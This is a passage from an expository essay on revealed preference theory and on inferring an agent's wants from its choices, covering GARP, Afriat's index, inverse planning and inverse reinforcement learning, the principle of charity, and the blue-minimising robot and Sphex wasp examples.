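pⱼ·xⱼ ≤ pⱼ·xᵢ.

In words, whenever she buys xⱼ, xᵢ must cost at least as much as xⱼ. The axiom allows ties, so a shopper who likes two baskets equally may buy one this week and the other next week at the same prices.

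Suppose apples cost 2 and pears cost 1, and a shopper buys four apples and one pear for 9. She could have bought one apple and four pears for 6, so she has revealed that she prefers the basket with more apples. The next week, apples cost 1 and pears cost 2. She buys one apple and four pears for 9, when four apples and one pear would have cost 6, which reveals the opposite preference. No utility function in which more fruit is always better can fit both purchases.

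In 1967, the economist Sydney Afriat proved that GARP is the only condition an observer needs to check. For any finite list of prices and purchases, the purchases satisfy GARP if and only if there is a utility function u, on which more is always better, such that

u(xᵢ) ≥ u(x) for every basket x with pᵢ·x ≤ pᵢ·xᵢ.

That is, the value of u for each basket she bought was at least as high as for any other basket she could have afforded. Beck (2024) notes in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* that Afriat also showed how to construct such a function from the data. Economists use such functions to predict what people will choose from menus not in the data.

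To see how this works, take another shopper who faces the same two sets of prices but spends 6 each week and buys more of whichever fruit is cheaper. She buys one apple and four pears in the first week, and four apples and one pear in the second. The basket she leaves behind would have cost 9 each time, so she could not have bought it and there is no contradiction. For a apples and b pears, Afriat's method can give

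u(a, b) = min(2a + b, a + 2b).

This function calculates the basket's value at each week's prices and takes the lower figure. No basket she can afford in either week scores more than 6, and both of her baskets score 6.

But √a + √b also fits her purchases, and the two functions give different rankings for some baskets she has not yet chosen between. Between ten pears and three of each fruit, min(2a + b, a + 2b) ranks the pears higher, by 10 to 9, whereas √a + √b ranks the mixed basket higher, by about 3.46 to 3.16. Her purchases so far do not show which she would take. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) raise a similar problem for machine-learning methods that infer a person's utility function from choices, since the data do not single out one function without further assumptions.

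A good fit doesn't show that the shopper has a utility function in mind. Someone who always spends half her money on apples and half on pears will satisfy the generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) at any prices, even if she has never compared two baskets, because her rule happens to maximise the quantity of apples multiplied by the quantity of pears.

### Measuring the size of a contradiction

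GARP is a pass-or-fail test, and a long record of purchases may fail it because of one slip. In the early 1970s, Afriat proposed an index of how far choices are from passing. The observer picks a share e between 0 and 1 and counts a basket as one the shopper could have bought only if it cost no more than that share of what she spent:

e × pᵢ·xᵢ ≥ pᵢ·xⱼ.

The index is the largest e at which no contradiction remains. The shopper who bought more of the dearer fruit spent 9 each week, while the other basket would have cost 6. At e = 0.9, her reduced budget is 8.10, which is still more than the other basket costs, so the contradiction remains. At e = 2/3, the reduced budget is exactly 6. Each purchase then shows only that she likes the basket she bought at least as much as the other, and the two choices are consistent if she likes the baskets equally. Her index is therefore 2/3.

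Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index*, interpret the missing third as waste, because a shopper with a low index spends more than she needs to in order to reach the utility she is aiming for. In the fruit example, the shopper spent 18 over the two weeks, but she could have bought the same two baskets for 12 in the opposite order. *Relaxed Optimization* (2020) proposes a different index of inconsistency, which can be understood as measuring how far people misperceive their own tastes.

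A high score means little if almost anyone would get one. Suppose a shopper has 9 to spend, can buy fractions of a fruit, and chooses at random, with every point on her budget line equally likely. She contradicts herself only if she buys more than three apples in the week when apples are expensive and more than three pears in the week when pears are expensive. Each has a probability of 1/3, so she fails with probability 1/9, which means a person with no preferences would pass this test eight times out of nine.

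A test is even weaker if only the shopper's income changes and prices stay the same. Nobody can fail it, because the larger budget includes every basket in the smaller one, and the basket she buys with the larger budget is too expensive for the smaller one. A demanding test needs many budgets that differ in relative prices, so that each includes some baskets that the others exclude.

### Twenty-five choices by 1,182 people

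*Who Is (More) Rational?* (Choi, Kariv and colleagues, 2014) used such a test on 1,182 adults in the Netherlands, recruited from an online panel designed to represent the country's Dutch-speaking population. Each person saw 25 budget lines and chose a position on each, which set how many points went into each of two accounts. A computer drew the lines at random, so the rate of exchange between the accounts changed from round to round. At the end, it selected one round and one account, each with an equal chance, and the person received 25 euro cents for every point in that account.

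The choices were therefore about risk. Someone who put the same number of points in both accounts was sure of the payment, while someone who put everything in the cheaper account got more on average but might get nothing. GARP allows either approach, and anything in between, as long as some utility function fits the choices. With 25 budget lines there are 300 pairs to compare, so the test is hard to pass by luck.

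Choi, Kariv and colleagues reported an average index of 0.881 in their 2013 working paper, so they had to reduce people's budgets by about 12 per cent on average to remove the contradictions. An earlier laboratory experiment with students and staff at Berkeley had found an average of 0.954, even though its 50 budget lines made the test harder. In the Dutch sample, the average was 3.3 percentage points lower for people with low incomes than for those with high incomes, 2.6 points lower for those with less education, 2.4 points lower for women than for men, and 5.1 points lower for old people than for young people.

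The study also found that more consistent people tended to be wealthier. Household wealth was 15 to 19 per cent higher for each standard deviation increase in the consistency score of the person who managed the finances, after allowing for income, education, occupation and family structure. Adding earlier years' income hardly changed the estimate. The researchers take this as evidence of an ability to make good decisions that matters well beyond the experiment. The finding is a correlation, and the main estimate comes from only 517 households, but it would be surprising if the scores were just noise.

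It is less clear that a high score indicates good decisions. Someone who puts every point into the same account in all 25 rounds gets a perfect score, because she maximises the number of points in that account. But both accounts are equally likely to pay, and the other would often give her more points at the same risk. The researchers found 29 people who did almost exactly this.

To detect this kind of mistake, Choi and colleagues added to each person's 25 choices their mirror images, with the accounts and their prices swapped. The inconsistent fruit shopper's two purchases are mirror images of this kind. If the fruits were accounts, her first week's purchase would be enough to show inconsistency, because she put more into the more expensive account, which conflicts with the mirror image of that choice. Across the Dutch sample, the average index fell to 0.733 with the mirror images included.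 Unlike GARP alone, this test assumes that people should care only about their chances of getting various sums, and not about which account the money comes from.

With only two accounts, any record of choices that contains a longer cycle also contains a contradiction between two choices, so a test of the weak axiom would have detected the inconsistency. Some later experiments use three accounts, where people's choices can satisfy the weak axiom and still violate GARP.

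### The second-largest slice

Choi and colleagues note that a person can also fail the test because their choices depend on something that changes between occasions and that the observer hasn't recorded. The economist Amartya Sen based a general objection on such cases. For example, a guest at a college tea party might always take the second-largest slice of cake to avoid seeming greedy. From a small, a medium and a large slice, he takes the medium one. If someone else takes the large slice first, he takes the small one. He then appears to rank medium above small and also small above medium.

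Sen (1993) argues in *Internal Consistency of Choice* that the idea of purely internal consistency is confused, because nobody can tell whether a set of choices is consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the agent's objectives, values or norms. The arrows in the observer's diagram look like a contradiction only because the observer treats a medium slice as the same option whatever else is on the plate.

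A menu can also change what an agent knows. Bhattacharyya and colleagues discuss a case from R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa's 1957 book *Games and Decisions*. A man in an unfamiliar restaurant orders fish when the waiter offers only steak or fish. The waiter then remembers that there are also snails and frog's legs, and the man changes his order to steak. He wants neither of the new dishes, but he believes that only good restaurants serve them and that only good restaurants can cook a steak. He would always rather have a good steak than fish, so his ranking has not changed. The tea-party guest's case is different because whether a slice looks greedy depends on which other slices are offered, even if the guest already knows everything about them.

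In both cases, a fuller description of the options removes the contradiction. Suppose we describe each slice by its size and by whether it is the largest on the plate. The menus that can be made from the three slices then contain four options: a small slice, a medium slice with a larger one beside it, a medium slice that is the largest, and a large slice. The guest's choices all fit one ranking: a medium slice with a larger one beside it comes first, then a small slice, then any slice that is the largest on the plate.

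The same remedy can remove any inconsistency. An observer can treat an option as a different one on each menu, so that "brownies when there is crème caramel" and "brownies when there is not" are unrelated. For the three slices, this gives nine options instead of four, each on only one menu. No choice can then contradict another, so the observer can always find a ranking, just as he can always find a goal for a stone.

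The description with four options doesn't have this fault. If the guest took the medium slice from the full plate but the large one when only medium and large were left, he would contradict himself even under that description. The description is also plausible because of what we know about people at tea parties. Kalai and colleagues point out that an observer who saw only the guest's choices, and didn't know they concerned cake, would have no reason to think of greed.

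### Limits on redescription

Philosophers have tried to say which descriptions of the options an observer may use. According to Beck, Roberto Fumagalli allows a feature in the description of an option only if there is evidence that the agent's preferences depend on it. This rule would allow "looks greedy" for someone who behaves differently when nobody is watching. But the observer must then know something about the agent's preferences before applying a test that was supposed to reveal them.

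The philosopher Johanna Thoma tries to avoid this problem in her paper *In defence of revealed preference theory* (2020). She accepts that economists need to know what people believe about their options, but denies that they need to know what motivates them. Beck quotes her two conditions for describing the options. The description must agree with the agent's beliefs about the options and their consequences, and it must include any feature whose perceived presence or absence would change the agent's choice.

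Beck replies that a feature changes someone's choices because she cares about it, so an observer who follows Thoma's rule is in effect collecting information about motives. Thoma could answer that the observer can find out that a feature changes someone's choices without knowing why. Even so, the rule excludes very little, only features that the agent doesn't notice or that make no difference to the choice. If the man who switched to brownies noticed the crème caramel, and noticing it changed his choice, then the rule requires the observer to treat brownies with crème caramel on the menu as a different option. This removes the inconsistency in his choices without explaining it.

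A better limit would require a description to apply to menus the observer has not yet seen. "Looks greedy" meets this requirement because it implies that the guest should take the largest slice when he is alone in the kitchen with the leftovers. If he takes the second-largest there too, the explanation is wrong. "Brownies when there is crème caramel" does not predict what the man will choose when there is ice cream, and adding a separate entry for every menu would only repeat the choices already recorded.

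How an observer describes the options can affect which explanation suits the woman who keeps no cake at home. If "cake she asked for" and "cake someone gave her" are different options, she can consistently reject the first and accept the second, which suits the idea that she has a hidden objective. The observer could instead distinguish cake she decides on a day ahead from cake in front of her, which suits the idea of conflicting sub-processes. Her choices fit a ranking under both descriptions. To find out which is better, a colleague could ask her on Monday whether she would like him to bring her a slice on Tuesday. She should accept if she rejects only cake she has asked for, and refuse if she rejects any cake she decides on a day ahead.

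### Patterns in choice or causes of choice

Thoma and the philosopher Daniel Hausman disagree about what a ranking is once an observer has found one. For Thoma, saying that a woman prefers coffee to tea means only that she chooses coffee over tea, or would if she had the choice. Hausman (2023), in *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, holds that preferences are mental states that, together with beliefs, cause choices. He calls them "total" because they take in everything the agent finds relevant to the choice, such as taste, cost and moral scruples, leaving only beliefs and constraints as other influences on it. Dietrich and List hold a view similar to Hausman's.

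If a preference is only a pattern of choices, it seems circular to say that the woman chose coffee because she preferred it. Vredenburgh (2019), in *Unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, answers that an explanation need not name a cause. It can also bring many separate facts under one description, as a utility function does when it covers hundreds of purchases. Beck thinks this concedes too much. In his view, a utility function also provides information about the mechanism behind the choices, because it rules out every mechanism that could not have produced them all.

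Beck discusses Thoma's example of a woman who drinks coffee on most days because she likes the taste, but drinks tea before important meetings to keep calm. An observer who never sees her on the day of a meeting will conclude that she always ranks coffee above tea. This conclusion accurately records what she has done but is false as a claim about what goes on inside her. The argument is effective against anyone who identifies preferences with actual choices. It is less effective against Thoma, who also counts the choices the woman would make, because the woman would choose tea before a meeting.

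Thoma uses the same example against Hausman. To fit the woman's choices with one ranking, the observer has to describe the options as "coffee on a day without an important meeting", "tea on a day with one", and so on. The woman probably has no attitude towards options described so finely. She likes the taste of coffee, and on some mornings she wants to stay calm. Hausman accepts that real preferences concern roughly described options, and regards a ranking that holds in every context as an idealisation, harmless for many purposes. In her *Reply to Hausman* (2023), Thoma answers that the descriptions that make someone's choices consistent may not be the ones under which her mental states explain those choices. She advises economists to describe the options in whatever way best captures the choices, and only then to ask which mental states produce the pattern.

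This seems sensible advice for someone who can observe only behaviour, since he can use the test before he has a theory of the agent's mind. Following the philosopher Francesco Guala, Hausman grants that a view of preferences as dispositions to choose can cover committees, animals and robots, while his own view covers only human beings.

But Hausman has a stronger argument, about beliefs. In an example of Guala's, Vincent and Tony both go to the Pizza Bella Napoli. Vincent goes because he prefers it to the Pizza Vesuvio. Tony prefers the Vesuvio but wrongly believes it is closed. Thoma would say that they chose from different menus, because Tony didn't think the Vesuvio was an option. Hausman replies that an observer can then no longer infer the menus from behaviour alone. To discover that Tony thinks the Vesuvio is closed, the observer would have to make assumptions about what Tony wants,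 which is what the observer was trying to find out.

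## Separating what an agent wants from its beliefs and mistakes

Tony may have gone to the Pizza Bella Napoli because he likes it best, because he wrongly believed that the Vesuvio was closed, or because he set out for the Vesuvio and took a wrong turn. People's actions depend on what they want, what they believe and how well they act on both, but an observer sees only the actions. The observer can start to work out what Tony wants by making assumptions about his beliefs and mistakes.

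### Inverse planning

Planning starts from a goal and works out what to do. Inverse planning starts from what someone did and works back to the goal. The observer needs a model of how an agent with a given goal would act. He uses it to calculate how probable the observed actions would be under each goal he is considering, and then applies Bayes' rule:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal).

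The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", and P(goal) is how probable he thought the goal before he saw anything.

The model has to allow for mistakes, or a single wrong step would permanently rule out a goal. In the noisy-choice model, an agent chooses option x with probability proportional to exp(βu(x)), where u(x) is the utility of x and β measures how reliably the agent chooses better options over worse ones. If β is zero, the agent chooses at random. The larger β is, the more often the agent takes the best option. When β is positive, the agent is less likely to make mistakes that lose more utility.

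Suppose a woman is walking to either A or B and a wall is in her way. She can go round it or through a gap. Both routes to A are equally long, but the gap saves two steps on the way to B. She goes round. If each step costs one unit of utility and β is 1, someone heading for A would go round with probability 0.5, and someone heading for B with probability 1/(1 + e²), or about 0.12. If the two goals were equally probable at the start, the probability of A is now 0.5/(0.5 + 0.12), or about 0.81. Without the gap, she would have had to go round whether she was heading for A or B, so an observer would have learned nothing about her goal.

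The answer also depends on how competent he thinks she is. If β is 2, the probability of A rises to 0.97, and if β is zero, it stays at 0.5.

### Guessing where an alien is going

In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) tested whether people infer goals in this way. They present their model as a mathematical version of the intentional stance. In their first experiment, sixteen volunteers at MIT watched a dot move through a maze with three possible goals, A, B and C. The researchers told the volunteers that the dot was an intelligent alien heading for one of them. Partway through, the animation stopped and the volunteers rated how likely each goal was. Across 99 animations, the researchers varied the alien's path, the position of C and whether the wall in the middle had a gap.

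In a second experiment, another 16 people saw a longer stretch of each path and judged which goal the alien had at an earlier point. In a third, 23 people watched up to four complete trips by the same alien, then predicted which of two routes it would take from a new starting place.

The researchers compared these judgements with the predictions of four models. Three were versions of inverse planning that differed in the kind of goal the alien could have. The fourth was a rule of thumb, based only on the alien's latest move, that its goal was whatever it had just moved towards. The table gives the correlation between each model's predictions and people's average judgements, where 1 is a perfect match.

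| Model | Current goal | Earlier goal | Route from a new start |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Goal that can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Final goal with a possible stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Latest move only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The rule of thumb did almost as well as the best model in the first experiment, because in most animations the alien's latest move pointed the same way as the rest of its path. It failed where the latest move was ambiguous. When an alien had gone round the wall although there was a gap, people rated A nearly twice as likely as B, since an alien heading for B would have used the gap, but the rule of thumb made A and B about equally likely. So people seem to take into account the whole path and the routes the alien could have taken but didn't.

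No single model performed best in all three experiments. In the third, people concluded that the alien wanted to visit a particular spot if its trips from several starting places all detoured through that spot, and they were more confident when the detour was long. A model that let the goal change at any time could explain each detour but couldn't predict the next one.

The experiments are better evidence of how people guess goals than of whether they guess correctly. The volunteers already knew that the dot was an agent and where it might be going, and in the models it knew the whole maze, so nobody had to work out what it believed. Even in this simple setting, a detour could be explained by either a mistake or a change of goal. The model with one fixed goal could explain it only as a mistake, and in the first experiment that model fitted people's judgements best with β at 0.5. The model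 with changing goals could also explain it as a change of goal, so it fitted best with β at 2, which describes a more competent agent.

### Inverse reinforcement learning

In machine learning, the same idea is called inverse reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning trains a program to collect as much reward as it can, where a reward function assigns a number to each action in each situation. The reward function serves as a utility function. Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to infer the reward function from an agent's behaviour.

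Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe how the methods developed. The first, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published in 2000, looked for the reward function under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. Most researchers later adopted Brian Ziebart and colleagues' 2008 method, which uses the noisy-choice model. The reward function is worth recovering because a program that only copies a person can't do better than the person and may fail in unfamiliar situations. A record of how a driver turned the wheel on one road doesn't help on another, but the goal of getting there without hitting anything applies to both.

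Now take the woman who keeps no cake at home. Suppose that over a hundred evenings with friends, someone puts a slice in front of her each time and she eats it on eighty of them. Under the noisy-choice model, the ratio of the two probabilities is

P(eats) / P(leaves) = exp(β[u(cake) − u(no cake)]) = 80/20 = 4,

and therefore

β[u(cake) − u(no cake)] = ln 4 ≈ 1.39.

Her choices determine only this product. She may like cake by 1.39 units and have a β of 1, or like it by 13.9 units and have a β of 0.1. The difference matters little if we only want to know which option she likes better, because the unit of utility is arbitrary. But she may also *dislike* cake by 1.39 units and have a β of −1, which would mean that she tends to pick whatever she likes less. The two minus signs cancel, so she would still eat the slice on 80 per cent of evenings. Offering her fruit as well would give us another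 product, but reversing the signs of β and every utility would still leave all the probabilities unchanged.

The usual solution is to assume that β is positive. This rules out the woman who dislikes cake and picks it for that reason, but it also rules out a much more plausible woman, who wants to go without cake and usually gives in. Her mistakes are regular, but the model treats mistakes as random, so with a positive β, anyone who eats the slice on more than half of the evenings must prefer eating it to leaving it.

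When people make the same mistake repeatedly, a method that assumes mistakes are random will infer the wrong preferences. Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman, whose work Armstrong and Mindermann cite, instead built particular weaknesses into their model of how people plan, such as looking only a few steps ahead, and inferred the weakness and the preferences together. This can work if the observer knows which weaknesses to look for.

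### Any want fits some planner

Armstrong and Mindermann consider an observer who doesn't know how an agent turns what it wants into actions. They assume he knows the agent's whole policy π, so he can predict what it would do in every situation. They split the explanation of this policy into a reward function R, which represents what the agent wants, and a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy. A pair fits if p(R) = π.

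Their first theorem states that for any policy π and any reward function R, some planner produces π from R. The one-line proof takes p to be the planner that produces π whatever reward function it receives, including R. For example, the woman may want only to collect stamps and have a planner that would make her behave exactly as she does whatever she wanted.

Anyone who tries to help her could therefore do badly. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever the helper does, she might have a reward function under which he falls short of the best outcome by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

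Nobody would take the stamp collector seriously, and the natural reply is that we should prefer simpler explanations. The main argument of the paper is that simplicity doesn't help. It measures the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and considers three absurd pairs:

- The woman wants nothing, and her planner produces her behaviour regardless.
- She gets a reward of 1 for doing whatever her policy prescribes at that moment and 0 for anything else, and she always takes the action with the highest immediate reward. (This is close to the utility function that makes a machine want to spin its wheel.)
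- She gets −1 for doing what her policy prescribes and 0 for anything else, and she always takes the action with the *lowest* immediate reward.

All three pairs fit her policy perfectly and are about as simple as a fitting pair can be. Running the planner on the reward function in any fitting pair reproduces the policy, so no fitting pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. Each of the absurd pairs consists of the policy plus a few lines of code.

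An absurd pair can contain a sensible account of her appetites and weaknesses as a subroutine, use it to calculate what she will do, and attach the wrong wants to the result. So the sensible account need not be favoured, even if it is the shortest way to generate everything she does. Orseau and colleagues had to deal with a similar trick, in which someone turns an agent into a device by adding the planner's code to the description of the goal.

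Reversing the signs creates a different problem. We can make a new pair from the sensible one by replacing the reward function with its negative and using a planner that treats each reward function as the original planner treated its negative. The new pair fits the woman's behaviour just as well and is about as complex, but it reverses everything she wants. This is the cake example with β at −1, extended to her whole life.

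Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that the sensible pair is probably *more* complex than the absurd ones. A sensible pair has to specify how far each decision falls short of what the person wants. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much those people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's wants and mistakes would have to include the size of every such effect. It would also have to settle questions people disagree about, since observers from different cultures explain the same behaviour differently, and some people change their minds about which choice is rational after hearing an argument. The theorem about reversed signs doesn't depend on this conjecture, and it shows that simplicity alone is not enough to distinguish what someone wants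 from the opposite.

### Why watching for longer does not help

More observation resolves some kinds of ambiguity. If a shopper has only faced two sets of prices, seeing what she buys at new prices will narrow down her utility function. An observer who knows that an agent acts optimally can learn its reward function, apart from harmless changes of scale, by watching it in enough different environments. But the argument about planners assumes the observer already knows what the agent would do in every situation, so more observation can't resolve the ambiguity it describes.

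Even a definite assumption about the agent may not be enough. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2024) study agents that discount later rewards the way people seem to. They show that inverse reinforcement learning generally cannot recover enough information about these agents' rewards to identify the best policy for them.

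According to Armstrong and Mindermann, the observer needs normative assumptions. These are assumptions he cannot derive from behaviour, about which wants are likely or what counts as roughly rational. The woman's choices, for example, fit two different assumptions. He might assume that she chooses best a day ahead, with no cake in sight, in which case her lunch orders show what she wants and the slices she eats are mistakes. Or he might assume that she chooses best when she can see and smell what is on offer, in which case she wants the cake and her lunch orders are the mistakes.

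People often agree about who is being irrational, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about how to separate what someone wants from their mistakes. They hope that a few weak assumptions, combined with data, will be enough. One attempt they find promising starts with a planner that makes only random mistakes and adjusts it to fit the behaviour of an agent whose mistakes are systematic.

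### How far the argument reaches

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that in a strange enough language, the single character "0" could stand for the sensible pair, while every other pair took millions of characters. They therefore restrict their results to "reasonable" languages, in which a few basic operations are short to write, such as running a planner on a reward function or putting a minus sign in front of the reward function. Ordinary programming languages meet this condition. Someone could design a language in which human wants are short to describe, but they would have to know what human wants are like, and would be putting the normative assumptions into the language.

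The phrase "about as complex" is a weaker point, because the theorems allow the lengths of two pairs to differ by some small constant. If a simplicity rule halves a pair's probability for each extra bit, a difference of 20 bits makes one pair about a million times more probable than the other. The proofs don't show which pair such a difference would favour, though it would be surprising if it reliably favoured the true one, since "take the highest" and "take the lowest" are equally short instructions.

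Other measures of complexity don't rule out the absurd pairs either. Counting computing time as well as length doesn't penalise them, because they can run the policy directly and take hardly any longer than it does. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude the three pairs in the list, but a combination that uses one absurd pair in some situations and another in the rest could still meet the requirement.

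The argument also assumes that behaviour is the only evidence. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, which beats anything he could have except four tens, but he has been betting very confidently. She calls rather than folding. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to seduce him by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that he has the better hand. Both explanations lead her to call, even though the two wants are exact opposites in this game.

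If we could read the program in Alice's head, we could see whether it uses the cards or Bob's manner to estimate her chances, provided we knew which part of the program represents which. Labels may tell us this in a computer program, but brains have no labels. In practice, we would watch what Alice does when she knows Bob's hand. If she calls only when she is ahead, we would conclude that she wants money. This is good evidence, but only because we assume that she isn't trying to do the opposite of what she wants. So looking inside an agent can rule out explanations that behaviour leaves open, but we must still interpret what we find.

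### The rule of charity

The philosopher Donald Davidson had met a similar problem decades earlier. He considered an interpreter who doesn't know a speaker's language and can tell only which sentences she accepts as true, and when. Whether she accepts a sentence depends on what it means and on what she believes, and the interpreter knows neither. Davidson's solution is the principle of charity, by which the interpreter assumes that her beliefs are mostly true and consistent by his own standards, and works out the meanings from there. Davidson thought the interpreter has to assume this, because if no interpretation makes a creature's beliefs largely true and consistent, we have no reason to suppose that it has beliefs at all.

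David Lewis gave the rule of charity a different form in 1974. He imagined that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl and want to know what he believes, wants and means. Lewis said we should ascribe to Karl the beliefs and desires he ought to have given the life he has led, including the errors we would have made in his place. In 1983 he added that fitting the behaviour is not enough, because anyone can scramble a sensible set of beliefs and desires into a perverse set that fits equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann later reached much the same conclusion about planners and rewards, and they would call the rule of charity a normative assumption.

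Dennett's recipe for ascribing beliefs and desires is close to Lewis's, though it relies more on natural selection.

The principle of charity rules out implausible readings, such as the woman who picks cake because she dislikes it and the secret stamp collector. It is less useful for choosing between readings that were already plausible. The woman ought to want both to stay healthy and to eat nice things, so either desire is consistent with the principle.

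Davidson and Dennett disagree about what it means when several interpretations fit the same behaviour. Engel (1995), in *Le « patternalisme » de Dennett*, explains that Davidson compares interpretation to measuring temperature, where we can assign numbers in more than one way and the facts are whatever stays the same under all of them. Dennett denies that there need be a stable fact behind rival interpretations, even when they differ in substance. Davidson's comparison suits a change in the unit of utility, which is like changing from Celsius to Fahrenheit. It doesn't suit a reversal of signs, because liking cake and disliking it are different attitudes rather than one attitude measured on two scales.

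### Stich's objection

If charity means assuming that people are rational, it seems to leave no room for their mistakes. The philosopher Stephen Stich raised this objection to Dennett in the early 1980s, in *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (reprinted in Stich 2011). He argues that an ideally rational system never holds contradictory beliefs and believes everything that follows from what it believes. People fall short of this all the time, and we can easily describe how. An astronaut sends his craft into a spin because he forgot to allow for a nearby asteroid, though he knew about it and could see it through the window. A boy at a lemonade stand gives two cents too little in change. Stich concludes that the boy is not yet good at sums, rather than that he believes a quarter is worth 23 cents or wants to cheat.

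Desires raise the same difficulty. In another of Stich's examples, a man knows that one taste of chocolate will give him a week of painful hives, stares at a bar by the checkout for a minute, then buys and eats it. He wants the chocolate, but nobody would say that he ought to. We couldn't say that he wants it under a theory that ascribes only the desires an agent ought to have. Such a theory also couldn't describe the errors in reasoning that psychologists study.

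Stich finds two replies in Dennett's writings. In the "hard line", Dennett keeps the ideal of rationality and holds that talk of beliefs breaks down where people depart from it. He argues that if a man seems to believe both a claim and its opposite, any evidence that he believes one is the best possible evidence against his believing the other. Dennett compares building a permitted amount of error into the theory of belief to adding a rule to chess that allows a certain number of illegal moves per game. When there are too many lapses, he says, the observer should switch to the design stance. He also suggests that natural selection keeps such lapses rare.

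Stich answers that selection favours useful beliefs, which need not be true. An animal that falls ill after eating one berry may do well to avoid everything that looks like it, even if most of what it avoids is harmless. We also still talk about what the boy believes, despite his mistake. The hard line seems wrong about ordinary mistakes like his, the kind an observer meets most often.

On the "soft line", Dennett accepts that people correct their predictions using what they have learned about how others actually think, but insists that this knowledge rests on a framework of ideal rationality. Stich thinks this position is much better. It amounts to giving the agent an imperfect planner. The observer must then decide which imperfections to allow, and the argument about planners and rewards shows that observing behaviour is not enough to settle this.

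Stich would drop the ideal and measure other people against ourselves. He argues that when we ascribe a belief to someone, we are saying that she is in a state similar to the one that would lead us to assert it. We therefore find it easy to describe mistakes that we might make ourselves. He contrasts two workers after an accident. Oscar, a safety engineer, failed to see that his data implied danger, but nobody blames him because the theorem he needed was not proved until six months later. Otto had memorised a list of emergency rules, including one to order an evacuation if a red light flashed. He admits that he saw the light and remembered the rule, but says it never occurred to him to give the order. We can't imagine making that mistake, so we look for a hidden motive.

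This describes well how people judge one another, and it explains why they often agree. Its drawback as a method is that whether something counts as a mistake or a motive depends on the observer's own weaknesses. Someone who has often eaten cake after deciding not to will readily believe that the woman has lapsed, while someone who never has may suspect, as with Otto, that she wanted it all along.

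## Telling a pursued goal from a fixed routine

A goal can fit everything a system has done so far and still fail to predict what it does next. The toy that reaches its charger by following the walls behaves as if its goal were to reach the charger, but if someone moves the charger to the middle of the room, the toy keeps following the walls until its battery runs out.

### The blue-minimising robot

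The writer Scott Alexander describes a similar machine in *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* (2011), a robot with a camera and a laser on a turret. Its program makes it roll forward, sweep the scene with the camera and measure the colour of the image. If the amount of blue passes a threshold, the robot stops, fires at the blue area and then continues. Someone watching might take it for a surgical robot that kills cancer cells carrying a blue dye, or a weapon against terrorists in blue uniforms. Either way, they would probably call it a blue-minimiser.

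Alexander then puts the robot in a room with a grey projector that casts a hologram of a blue object. Destroying the projector would get rid of the blue. But the projector isn't blue, so the robot ignores it and fires at the hologram, and the beam passes straight through. The same thing happens every time the robot enters the room.

He also imagines fitting the camera with a colour-inverting lens that makes yellow things look blue and blue things look yellow. The robot does nothing to stop anyone fitting the lens, unless they are wearing blue. Afterwards it shoots yellow objects and leaves blue ones alone.

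To show that ignorance isn't the problem, Alexander adds a module with human-level intelligence that can watch the robot's behaviour but can't read its code. The module might conclude that its mission is to rid the world of blue. It can learn how holograms work, notice that the lens has inverted its vision and feel ashamed of shooting yellow things. The robot still behaves exactly as before, because its program doesn't use what the module knows.

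In the story, the robot asks three people what is wrong with it. The first says that robots care only about status and pretend to care about blue to impress allies. The second says that the robot contains several agents, one opposed to blue and one to yellow. The third says that the robot has to learn techniques for pursuing its goal. These answers match the three readings of the woman and the cake: a hidden objective, conflicting sub-processes, and one goal pursued badly.

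Alexander thinks each answer is partly right, but his own explanation is that the robot never had the goal. It is "a behavior-executor, not a utility-maximizer", so it does not minimise anything. Its builders may have wanted to kill terrorists, but they gave it a rule about blue pixels. He also rejects more elaborate goals, such as minimising whatever looks blue through the present camera except holograms, because they are tailored to behaviour we already know about.

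The example of the intelligent module is weaker evidence than it seems, because the module's knowledge can't affect the laser. We therefore can't infer the module's goals from the laser's behaviour, just as we wouldn't judge a woman's goals by what her arm did if someone else had taken control of it.

### The Sphex wasp

Philosophers have often drawn a similar lesson from a real animal. Digger wasps of the genus *Sphex* paralyse crickets and store them in a burrow as food for their young. A returning wasp leaves its cricket at the entrance, goes inside as if to check the burrow, then comes out and drags the cricket in. In 1963 the engineer Dean Wooldridge wrote that if someone moves the cricket a few inches away during the check, the wasp brings it back to the entrance and goes in to check again, and that one wasp did this forty times. Dennett and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter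 made the story famous, and Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for mechanical behaviour that looks intelligent.

Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, traced the anecdote to its source and found that the evidence had been mixed from the start. The French naturalist Henri Fabre reported the forty repeats in 1879, but he also described another colony of the same species whose wasps dragged the cricket straight in after a few trials. George and Elizabeth Peckham found an American wasp that did the same. In the 1980s, Jane Brockmann tested 31 wasps, moving each one's prey to as many as 15 different places. Twelve wasps repeated the visit every time, ten stopped repeating it and drew the prey in, five gave up looking for the prey, and four did not finish for other reasons.

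The repeated visits may also be useful. Walter Teschner observed in 1959 that some digger wasps turn round inside the burrow so they can come out head first and grab their prey. A wasp like this can't skip the visit without learning a new way to turn. Brockmann thought the visits helped because prey can easily get stuck when the wasp pulls it in backwards.

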